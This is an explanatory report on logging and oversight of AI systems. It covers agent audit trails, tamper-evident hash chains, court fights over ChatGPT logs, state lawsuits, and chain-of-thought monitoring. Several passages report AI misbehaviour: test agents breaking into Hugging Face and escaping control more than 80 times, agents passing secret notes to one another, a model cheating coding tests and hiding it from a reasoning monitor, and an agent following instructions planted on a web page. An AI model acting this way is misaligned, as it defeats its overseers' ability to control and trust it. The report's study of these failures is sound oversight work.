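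NHTSA publishes data from the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Without the description, a reader often can't tell whether an automated car caused a collision or was hit by another driver while waiting at a red light. Tesla and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, face the same reporting order. Through 2025, Tesla had NHTSA withhold its descriptions while Waymo let the public read most of its own, so outsiders can learn much more about Waymo's crashes.

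The order is still in use, in a narrower form. NHTSA amended it in 2025, giving companies more time to report serious crashes and dropping some minor driver-assistance crashes. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version did little about companies that under-report. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA had announced plans to propose a permanent rule. In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Companies were still reporting that summer. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, which draws on NHTSA's data, lists crashes from July 2026 involving Waymo and Zoox.

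Under-reporting also makes it hard to compare companies. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically transmit crash data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, so it may have to file more reports even if its cars are safer. AI developers that monitor their agents closely would have the same problem if regulators or journalists ranked them by number of reported incidents.

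## What should an AI agent's action log record, and how can outsiders check it?

An AI agent's action log contains only what its designers decided to record, and an investigator may discover months later that they left out the detail that mattered. The company that runs the agent usually holds the log, so outsiders need some way to check that nobody has edited it.

### One task, entry by entry

In this invented example, an office manager called Dana asks her company's booking agent to move her team's Thursday flights to Friday. The agent moves four bookings, including one for Sam, who left the team last month and has a separate meeting on Thursday. He finds out about the change at the airport. The table shows a log that would explain what happened, omitting the entries for the other three travellers.

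| Entry | Content | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | Version of the agent, version of the language model inside it, its standing instructions and its tools | Whether a recent update caused the fault |
| 2. Delegation | Dana's request, word for word, with her role and the time | Whether Dana asked for Sam's flight to move |
| 3. Permissions | The agent may change bookings until 6 p.m. and spend up to €400, with approval for each batch | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
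| 4. Input | The team list that the agent read, which was six weeks old | Why the agent treated Sam as a team member |
| 5. Proposal | Move four named bookings for €320 | What the agent intended before anyone approved it |
| 6. Approval | Dana approved after four seconds; her screen showed "4 bookings, €320" and no names | Whether Dana could have caught the mistake |
| 7. Tool call | The instruction to the airline to move Sam's booking | Which action affected Sam |
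| 8. Result | The airline's confirmation, the new flight and the fee | Whether the change took effect and how to reverse it |

From all eight entries, engineers can see that the agent relied on an outdated list and that the approval screen hid the names that would have let Dana notice the mistake. Without entry 4, they might spend weeks looking for a flaw in the model. If entry 6 read only "approved", Dana would appear to have agreed to move Sam's flight.

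Ojewale and colleagues want companies to log approvals and waivers, with the reasons for them, alongside technical events. They also imagine a hospital where an AI assistant drafts doctors' notes and patients with abnormal test results get late follow-up. Investigators would need to know how often doctors accepted drafts with hardly any edits. Thousands of four-second approvals would suggest that the human check had stopped working, but a yes-or-no approval field would not show how quickly doctors approved the drafts.

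AI agents' action logs have no settled format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and it expires in February 2027. The draft requires twelve fields in every record, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome, and whether the software wrote the record before or after the action.

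That last field matters because a record written afterwards can show that a booking changed, but not that anything checked the agent's permission first. For high-risk systems, the draft therefore requires a record before any action that moves money or changes something outside the agent, and expects another afterwards. But it makes the language model's identity optional, and none of the twelve fields records who gave the agent its task, so a log could meet the draft's requirements without naming Dana.

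Proposals also differ on whether to keep the content that passes through an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises organisations to retain at least prompts, outputs, tool calls and the agent's searches of stored documents. Sharif's draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit record, mainly for privacy. The record instead stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, and companies that want the content itself must keep it in a separate system. In Sam's case, an investigator could use the hash to confirm that a particular team list was the one the agent had read, but could not recover the list from the hash if nobody had kept a copy. A rule on how long to keep logs would therefore have to cover the separate system too.

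### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Much of the current debate goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which compared three ways for outsiders and deployers to learn who is using agents, where and for what. An *agent identifier* shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. *Real-time monitoring* checks an agent's actions as they happen. *Activity logs* record those actions for later review.

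An identifier on the booking request would let the airline see that software, rather than Dana, was changing the flights. The airline could then refuse agents that don't meet its security standards. The identifier might also link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the companies responsible. If several people complained about one agent, a regulator could use the card to find its deployer and ask for an investigation. But the identifier doesn't include a record of what the agent did.

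Monitoring could enforce Dana's €400 limit because the rule is clear, but it would probably miss the routine-looking change to Sam's flight. Chan and colleagues point out that monitoring has to flag problems immediately, so it can find only those that are recognisable at the time. However, it need not store anything, which appeals to businesses with confidential data. Some cloud providers already offered abuse monitoring without lasting logs. Google's version deleted them after 72 hours, so if Sam complained a week later, an investigator would have no logs to read.

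Logs can reveal harms that take time to emerge, such as bias in an agent's hiring decisions over several years. They can also help engineers write better rules for monitors. More detailed logs cost more, take more expertise to analyse and expose more about users, so Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more only where the risk is higher. They call for further study of all three measures and do not recommend adopting any immediately.

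*Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that agents, unlike people, can automatically produce detailed records of their own work, but that they work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Chris Painter, president of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during testing, because there is so much data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

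Shi and DiFranzo ask whether an investigator can trace an action from the permission that allowed it, through any checkpoint and independent check of the result, to a remedy. Of the 63 documents they reviewed, only six were clear about where a checkpoint would interrupt the agent, four about whether the check on its work was independent, and two about how to recover from a mistake. This suggests that each log entry should cite the entries it depends on. For example, if entry 7 records an action, it should cite the approval in entry 6 and the permission in entry 3. Otherwise, an investigator will have to guess from the times which approval covered which action.

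### Tasks that several agents share

Dana's agent could start a second agent, called a sub-agent, to handle part of the task, and the sub-agent could ask an outside travel company's agent to make the changes. By then, Dana's request to move "my team" for under €400 may have become "move these four bookings to Friday".

The travel company's log would show a valid request and a correct response, but not the spending limit or the outdated list. Dana's company would have records of the limit and the list, but not of the instruction that reached the airline. Even if both logs were accurate, a reader couldn't work out what happened to Sam from either one alone.

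When one agent hands a task to another, both need to record the exact task, the limits on it, the identity of each agent and a shared reference number. Sharif's draft requires the delegating agent to record who received the task and a hash of its description, but makes recording the limits optional. Agents that work in parallel keep separate logs, and the draft requires only the first agent's log to contain the link between them. If that entry went missing, someone reading the sub-agent's log might be unable to tell who had started the sub-agent.

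Sub-agents are also harder to stop. Shutting down Dana's agent might not stop its sub-agent from moving bookings. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no way to determine when an agent had created another.

Shi and DiFranzo point to research on "authenticated delegation", in which a permission has defined limits and the person who gave it can withdraw it. Dana's company could issue a signed permission listing the four bookings and the €400 limit, and the airline could check it before changing anything. The limit would then still apply after every handover. The signed permission would not have helped Sam, because his booking would have been on the list.

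### Models that people run themselves

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. If Dana ran the model this way, any full log would be only on her machine. She could delete it or never switch logging on, and the developer would receive nothing.

Chan and colleagues looked for other organisations that could require records. A cloud company could ask customers who run very large numbers of agents to prove that they use identifiers or logs, though this would miss customers with small operations and anyone using their own hardware. Airlines, banks and other services could deal only with agents that carry a trusted identifier, but an agent might get around this by using the ordinary website as a person would.

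Both ideas would also give a few companies a lot of power. A handful of cloud providers could watch much of what people do with agents, and users might have to choose from a short list of approved agents. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest limiting such requirements to risky services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. They also suggest considering voluntary compliance when deciding whether a user is liable for harm.

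When someone runs an agent privately, outsiders' best evidence will often be the records of whoever the agent dealt with. The airline would still know which booking changed, when, and through whose account, but not what Dana had asked for or what the agent had read.

### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and major modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The Article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Companies have to decide what to record for other high-risk systems.

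Article 19 requires providers (roughly, the developers) to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months could be too short for a hiring system whose bias takes years to detect. Sharif's draft recommends twelve months.

The two Articles cover only logs under the company's control, so the developer of a downloaded model may have no logs to keep. The Act also doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

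None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Sharif's draft, dated 19 August 2026, still gives the old date.

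Even then, Dana's booking agent and the Instagram support assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 12 would not require a log of either.

The closest equivalent in the United States is the voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the US government's preferred term for advanced AI. The document lists ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The fifth is to collect, retain and analyse evidence when responding to an incident, and the last three concern telling affected parties, the government and the public.

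Investigators can collect only what a system has already recorded, so gathering evidence depends on earlier preparation. The guidance advises developers to route any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, which is software that all the agent's traffic must pass through. The gateway can create a record that the agent does not write itself.

Inputs also need to be logged because of how the guidance defines a control incident. An event qualifies only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. Suppose an attacker hid instructions on a web page, and Dana's agent read the page and followed them. Under the guidance, that action would count as instructed, so it would not be the main cause of a control incident. If the log left out what the agent had read, an investigator could easily mistake the attack for the agent acting on its own.

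### How a hash chain reveals later changes

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same value, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Sharif's draft uses SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces values 64 characters long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value.

A hash chain combines each new entry with the value before it:

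hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function, hₙ₋₁ is the previous value and hₙ is the new one. Each value therefore depends on all earlier entries.

A toy function can show how this works. Let H(h, e) be the remainder after dividing 17h + e by 97. The log contains three booking fees, €25, €80 and €61, and the chain starts from 5. Later, somebody changes the €80 fee to €30.

| Value | Original log | Altered log |
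|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 17 × 5 + 25 = 110, remainder 13 | 13 |
| h₂ | 17 × 13 + 80 = 301, remainder 10 | 17 × 13 + 30 = 251, remainder 57 |
| h₃ | 17 × 10 + 61 = 231, remainder 37 | 17 × 57 + 61 = 1,030, remainder 60 |

Anyone who wrote down the final value, 37, can tell that the log was altered, even without having seen the original entries. The toy function is easy to cheat, because also changing the last fee to €38 would bring the final value back to 37. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement.

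A chain that stays inside the company proves little, since the company could change an entry and recalculate every later value within seconds. It could also delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still looked valid. To detect either change, someone outside the company has to hold a value from before it was made.

The company can provide this by regularly posting its latest hash publicly. This posting, called a commitment, ties the company to the log's contents without revealing them. It protects entries only once the hash is posted, so a company that posts once a day has up to a day to rewrite an entry. The draft suggests keeping each session's final hash in a separate system that allows additions but no changes, and it also supports dated receipts from outside timestamp services.

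Privacy law sometimes requires a company to delete an entry, which would normally break the chain. The draft solves this by replacing the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash and gives the reason for the deletion, so anyone can still check the rest of the chain. A company could abuse this to remove something embarrassing, but the gap would be visible and an investigator could ask about it.

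### Proving one entry without opening the rest

Sam may want proof that the entry about his flight is the one the company originally logged. With a simple hash chain, he would need information about every later entry to compute the posted value. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs.

The company first hashes each of the eight entries in the table separately. It then hashes those eight values in pairs to get four, hashes the four in pairs to get two, and hashes the two together to get a single value called the root. It posts only the root.

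To prove entry 7, the company gives Sam that entry and three other values: the hash of entry 8, the combined hash of entries 5 and 6, and the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. Software on Sam's phone could then check the proof in four steps:

1. Hash entry 7.
2. Combine the result with the hash of entry 8, which gives the value for entries 7 and 8.
3. Combine that with the value for entries 5 and 6, which gives the value for entries 5 to 8.
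4. Combine that with the value for entries 1 to 4, and compare the result with the posted root.

If the two match, entry 7 was in the log, in exactly those words, when the company posted the root. Sam can check this without seeing Dana's message or anything about the other travellers. The proof stays small as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one value to it. A log of about a million entries needs 20 values, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

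The hashes could still leak information if the hidden entries are easy to guess. If entry 8 could only be "confirmed" or "refused", Sam could hash both words and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a different random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveal that number only when opening the entry. Sharif's draft states that nobody can reverse its content hashes to recover the original data, but a computer can recover short, predictable data such as phone numbers by trying every possibility.

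The company can also hash each field of an entry separately. Sam could then see the action and the authority claimed for it, while the fee stayed hidden. He has to know the entry exists before he can ask for it, so it would be simplest for the company to send the proof with the notice about his changed flight. He could then show a court or a journalist what the company had recorded without needing access to anything else.

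The web already uses Merkle trees on a large scale in a system called Certificate Transparency. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then developed public logs whose operators can add certificates but cannot remove them without detection. Major browsers now reject public website certificates that lack evidence of logging.

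Certificate Transparency also lets outsiders check that a growing log still contains its old entries. If the log at Dana's company had four entries yesterday and has eight today, yesterday's root is the combined value for entries 1 to 4. The company would supply the value for entries 5 to 8, and anyone could combine it with yesterday's root and check that the result matches today's. Outsiders would also need to compare their roots with one another, because a dishonest company could show the regulator one version of its log and the public another.

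Web certificate logs are open to everyone, so a bank can search them and discover a certificate it never requested. Most entries in an agent log would stay private, so the public could not spot false ones, although posting the roots would still prevent quiet edits. The affected person is best placed to spot a false entry. If Sam received the entries about him, he would see that the log listed him as a member of Dana's team and could say that this was wrong.

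### Logs that are false or incomplete from the start

Cryptography can show that nobody has changed a record since a certain time, but not that the record was true when written or that the log is complete. If the agent recorded an approval that Dana never gave, the entry would pass every check described above. If the agent changed a fifth booking and logged nothing, the chain would show no gap.

Sharif's draft tries to reduce this risk by recommending that software separate from the agent write the log in more sensitive uses. This stops an agent from leaving out its own actions as long as they all pass through the recording software, but agents may find other routes. According to Johnson, the US guidance tells testers to search for places where agents could leave notes for one another and collaborate in secret. A log of approved tool calls would miss such notes.

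The draft also states that an independent recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That is true only if the recorder's owner has no such incentive either. When one company runs both the agent and the recorder, separating them protects the company from its agent but doesn't protect Sam from the company.

A record kept by someone with different interests is a better check. If the airline's log shows five changes from Dana's agent and the company's log shows four, the company's log is missing one. If the two firms had agreed on an identical format, they could compare hashes of each request without handing over the rest of their logs. But this works only for actions that reach another organisation. When an agent copies files within its developer's own network, the developer may hold the only records of it.

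In that case, an outside auditor could test whether the log is complete by having agents carry out harmless actions and checking whether those actions appear in it. If the log missed 5% of actions at random, 60 tests would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one gap. The guidance encourages developers to work with independent external auditors, although Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic already depend too much on a few small research groups. Random tests are good at finding careless logging, but they would be much less likely to expose a company that left out only embarrassing actions.

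## What do logs cost the people recorded in them, and when do courts open them?

The log of Dana's booking task could help Sam prove what went wrong, but it also contains information about both of them. It includes the words Dana typed and shows that she approved the changes after four seconds, which her manager could use against her. It also includes Sam's travel plans, although he never used the agent. A chatbot's logs can be far more sensitive, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages.

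### Keeping records and deleting them

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary. In many cases they must also delete it when the person asks, although an investigator would want everything kept. The regulation makes exceptions, such as for data a company needs for a legal claim, but the company has to justify what it keeps.

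One compromise is to delete records after a short period but suspend deletion if a dispute arises. Lawyers call this suspension a hold. When someone deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days, according to the company's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). But a hold can't recover records that have already been deleted. If Meta had kept its Instagram assistant's logs for only 30 days, then by the time it wrote to the victims it would have lost the records of the first months of abuse.

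Redaction removes names, addresses and other identifying details. It works poorly on long conversations, because someone who mentions a small town, a rare illness and an unusual job may be identifiable without a name.

A company can also encrypt each person's entries with a separate key. Destroying the key makes those entries unreadable, but outsiders can still check the hash chain if the company computed it from the encrypted text. Alternatively, the company could give half of each key to an outside body, so neither could open the entries alone. This would keep staff from browsing people's chats, but it could delay engineers who need to stop an attack within minutes.

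Access records, which list everyone who opened a log and when, discourage snooping if somebody reviews them.

The most private option is to record nothing. OpenAI offers some business customers "zero data retention", under which it never logs their prompts or the model's answers. If a product from one of those customers harms someone, OpenAI will have no transcript to examine, though the customer may have kept one.

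### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

A copyright case has tested several of these compromises. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other news publishers brought similar claims. One of the main questions is how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and the best evidence is in users' conversations.

In January 2025 the publishers asked for an order preserving all of ChatGPT's output. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused. She asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. Wang (2025) wrote in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that by May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without an order. She then ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for their deletion or a privacy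 law required it.

In its court filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and that no evidence justified it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The inference is plausible, but it doesn't establish what users deleted.

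The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. It also had no effect on customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. So most of the people who could no longer have their logs deleted were ordinary users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September 2025, in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had identified.

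OpenAI said in October 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored chats, and that it was not handing them to anyone at that time.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read users' chats. They first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, and the dispute later centred on a sample of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes this as a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, so most or all of it predates the preservation order.

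OpenAI offered to search the sample of 20 million chats and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work, arguing that the rest were private and irrelevant. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to remove identifying details and produce all of them. She reasoned that even chats that copied no articles could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, and how people use ChatGPT may affect whether it applies. She and the Times also pointed out that Anthropic had been willing to produce five million conversations in another case. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's choice set no precedent.

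Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports. The two safeguards were the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting who could see the chats. A critical commentary, *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, calls both "nonsense", because researchers have repeatedly traced supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. That is good evidence of a risk, though it doesn't show that anyone has identified a user from this sample.

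The publishers complained, conversely, that OpenAI had redacted so much that the chats were "unusable". Both complaints could be right, because software that removes people's names from a chat may also remove names from a quoted news article, yet leave in a description that identifies the user.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she also ordered it to hand over parts of its president's journal.

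In July, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, kept deleting after the preservation order, and replaced millions of the chats the publishers had requested for the sample. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it had no practical way to search its data when it had already run such searches. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain substantial copying. In response, Wang told both sides to propose a schedule for further briefs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026).

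OpenAI has since used the sample in its own defence. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), it told the court in October that its expert had found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations and that the publishers' experts had found similarly low rates. OpenAI could not have calculated that rate from only the chats that mentioned the publishers.

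Selective deletion by users could have made the figure too low. If, to use invented numbers, users had deleted 2% of ordinary chats but half of those containing copied articles, the rate in the remaining chats would be about half the true rate. Without those deletions, the sample would have contained about 47 copies instead of 24. That is still roughly one conversation in 425,000, so users could have hidden a common problem only by deleting nearly all the infringing chats. This calculation covers only deletion by users, not the publishers' claim that OpenAI itself distorted the sample. The figure also counts only verbatim copies, while the publishers object to close paraphrases as well.

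In early November the publishers were waiting for a ruling on whether they could win some claims without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

Lawyers and experts can study the 20 million chats under restrictions, but the public still cannot read them and gets only a few figures from partly redacted filings. A court order can therefore open a private log to a company's opponent without making it public.

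### Chats as evidence of injury

Some chat records become public as soon as a lawsuit begins. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed by a man who survived a suicide attempt, quotes messages in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him on the day of the attempt. Users can usually open their own chat history, so a plaintiff like him may not need the company's help to get the central evidence.

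A complaint quotes the passages that best support the plaintiff. A jury would also need to know what came before those passages and whether the chatbot had urged the user to get help. OpenAI's records could show things a user never sees, such as which safety systems reacted to a message and what staff did about it. The plaintiff can ask for these records in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

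Discovery is more important when the injured person wasn't the user. In one lawsuit, a woman claims that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions and that OpenAI knew he was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She cannot log in to his account, so if the chats prove her case, she will probably need a court, the police or the stalker himself to give her access.

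Private lawsuits of this kind are now common enough that California has a coordinated proceeding for them. Tech Observer describes one complaint that joined it in May 2026, about psychological harm between March and August 2025. Under a 30-day deletion policy, any chat the user deleted during that period would have been erased months before the filing.

### What the states have obtained

State attorneys general can demand records before they sue. They use subpoenas, which are legal orders to supply documents or testimony, often under laws against deceptive business practices. Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI in April 2026, after a mass shooting at Florida State University whose gunman had allegedly used ChatGPT. The state sued on 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Later that month New York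 served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users and others, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California opened an investigation, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

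The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those 27 are among the more than 80, OpenAI had disclosed no more than a third of them. The lawsuit made the total public, but an outside company can't learn from the total alone whether an agent entered its systems.

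The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort", including technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified. The court has not yet decided who is right, but the case suggests that a subpoena can make a company disclose an embarrassing number fairly quickly without making it hand over the logs behind that number.

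California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, but it could count them differently. The state also wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, and those could cost the company far more.

### Who can use the courts

The New York Times served its first requests for records in February 2024, and Stein affirmed the order for the 20 million chats more than 22 months later. The publishers count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings in their disputes over evidence. To inspect OpenAI's training data, their representatives had to travel to a room in San Francisco and use laptops that OpenAI supplied.

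A large newspaper can pay for that, but it wouldn't make sense for Sam to do so over a changed flight. Attorneys general can act for many people with small losses, and California sued only 47 days after its subpoena. But they choose their cases, and they are more likely to notice a famous break-in than scattered wrong bookings. Neither route helps people who never learn that an AI system harmed them. A notice with a reference number could tell Sam what to ask for and give him time to request a hold before the log expires.

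### Do lawsuits lead companies to record less?

US federal rules let a court penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence for a lawsuit it expects, but not a company that never created the record. So a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to log less.

A company also has reasons to keep logging. Its engineers need records to repair faults and detect abuse, and logs can support its defence, as OpenAI's figure of 24 copies does.

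There is little evidence about which incentive is stronger. OpenAI returned to its usual deletion policy when the preservation order ended, and gives privacy as its reason, but both that policy and its zero data retention option predate the order. The software developer Willison suggested, without figures, that paying customers might leave OpenAI for providers whose deletion promises the order did not override. Researchers could test this by comparing how long OpenAI and its rivals kept data before and after May 2025, and how many customers chose zero retention.

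Legal privilege could also keep information from investigators. In the United States, a company can usually withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, and much of the material it prepares for a lawsuit. Privilege is meant to let people speak frankly to their lawyers. It does not cover an ordinary log just because the company sends its lawyers a copy. But if lawyers direct the investigation of an incident, the company may be able to withhold the analysis that explains millions of log entries.

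The publishers asked the court to make OpenAI produce some internal evaluations made after the lawsuits began, or at least list them in a privilege log, which identifies the documents a party is withholding and why. The court refused but left the publishers free to ask again. Without the log, they can't easily tell whether OpenAI is withholding useful analyses or has none. The redactions that California complains about don't settle that question either, because companies also redact trade secrets and security details.

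## Who should see a model's chain of thought?

The log of Dana's booking task shows that her agent read a six-week-old team list, but not whether the model inside the agent noticed the date. The model's chain of thought might show this. If it included a line such as "this list may be out of date, but it will do", engineers would know to add a rule about old data. If it never mentioned the date, they would learn less, because a model's chain of thought can leave out things that affected its answer.

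Developers can show users this text in full, show them a summary, or hide it from users and keep it for their own monitoring.

### What users can see in late 2026

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives customers the full reasoning of its flagship models. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Programmers can ask for a summary written by a different model, but it is off by default on Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's other recent models.

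OpenAI's policy is much the same. OpenAI says in its developer guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, that it doesn't expose raw reasoning and sends a summary only on request. Google also offers "thought summaries" for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models. These policies apply to programmers who build products, so Dana would see a summary only if her company's software displayed it.

Anthropic used to disclose more of its models' reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, returned its reasoning in full. Anthropic switched to summaries for the Claude 4 models, but customers who needed the full text could still ask its sales team for it, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*.

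Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can read everything it writes. A user on OpenAI's forum points out in the thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* that this is true of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model.

Companies that hide a model's reasoning still monitor it internally, usually with automated systems. OpenAI's automated monitors check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, both for customers and within OpenAI, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model.

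### The case for hiding it

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning partly for competitive advantage and partly to keep the text useful for monitoring. Disclosure could make monitoring less useful because a developer that shows users every line will want those lines to be polite, relevant and free of anything embarrassing. If the developer rewarded good-looking reasoning during training, the model might learn to write better-looking reasoning without behaving any better.

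In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass either by writing working code or by cheating on the tests. A weaker model, acting as a monitor, caught 95% of the main types of cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. The team then penalised the reasoning model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. This stopped some of the cheating, but much of the rest continued without any sign of it in the model's reasoning.

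Penalising signs of cheating is a harsher intervention than asking for politeness. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did something milder: it rewarded its R1 model for reasoning in a single language because readers found mixed languages hard to follow, and it accepted a slight loss of performance. So developers do train reasoning for its appearance, but this example doesn't show that the text became less informative. Reasoning in one language may even be easier to monitor.

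A developer could also show the reasoning and promise never to train on how it looks, but outsiders would struggle to check that promise. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that outsiders often can't verify what pressure training put on the reasoning, and that developers are unlikely to reveal such details because they are commercially sensitive. Hiding the reasoning removes one motive to make it look good, without requiring anyone to trust a promise. Developers may still have other motives, such as expecting a court to order the reasoning's release.

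GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought revealed less about its reasoning than those of earlier models, even though OpenAI never showed customers the raw version and is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training. OpenAI is still investigating why.

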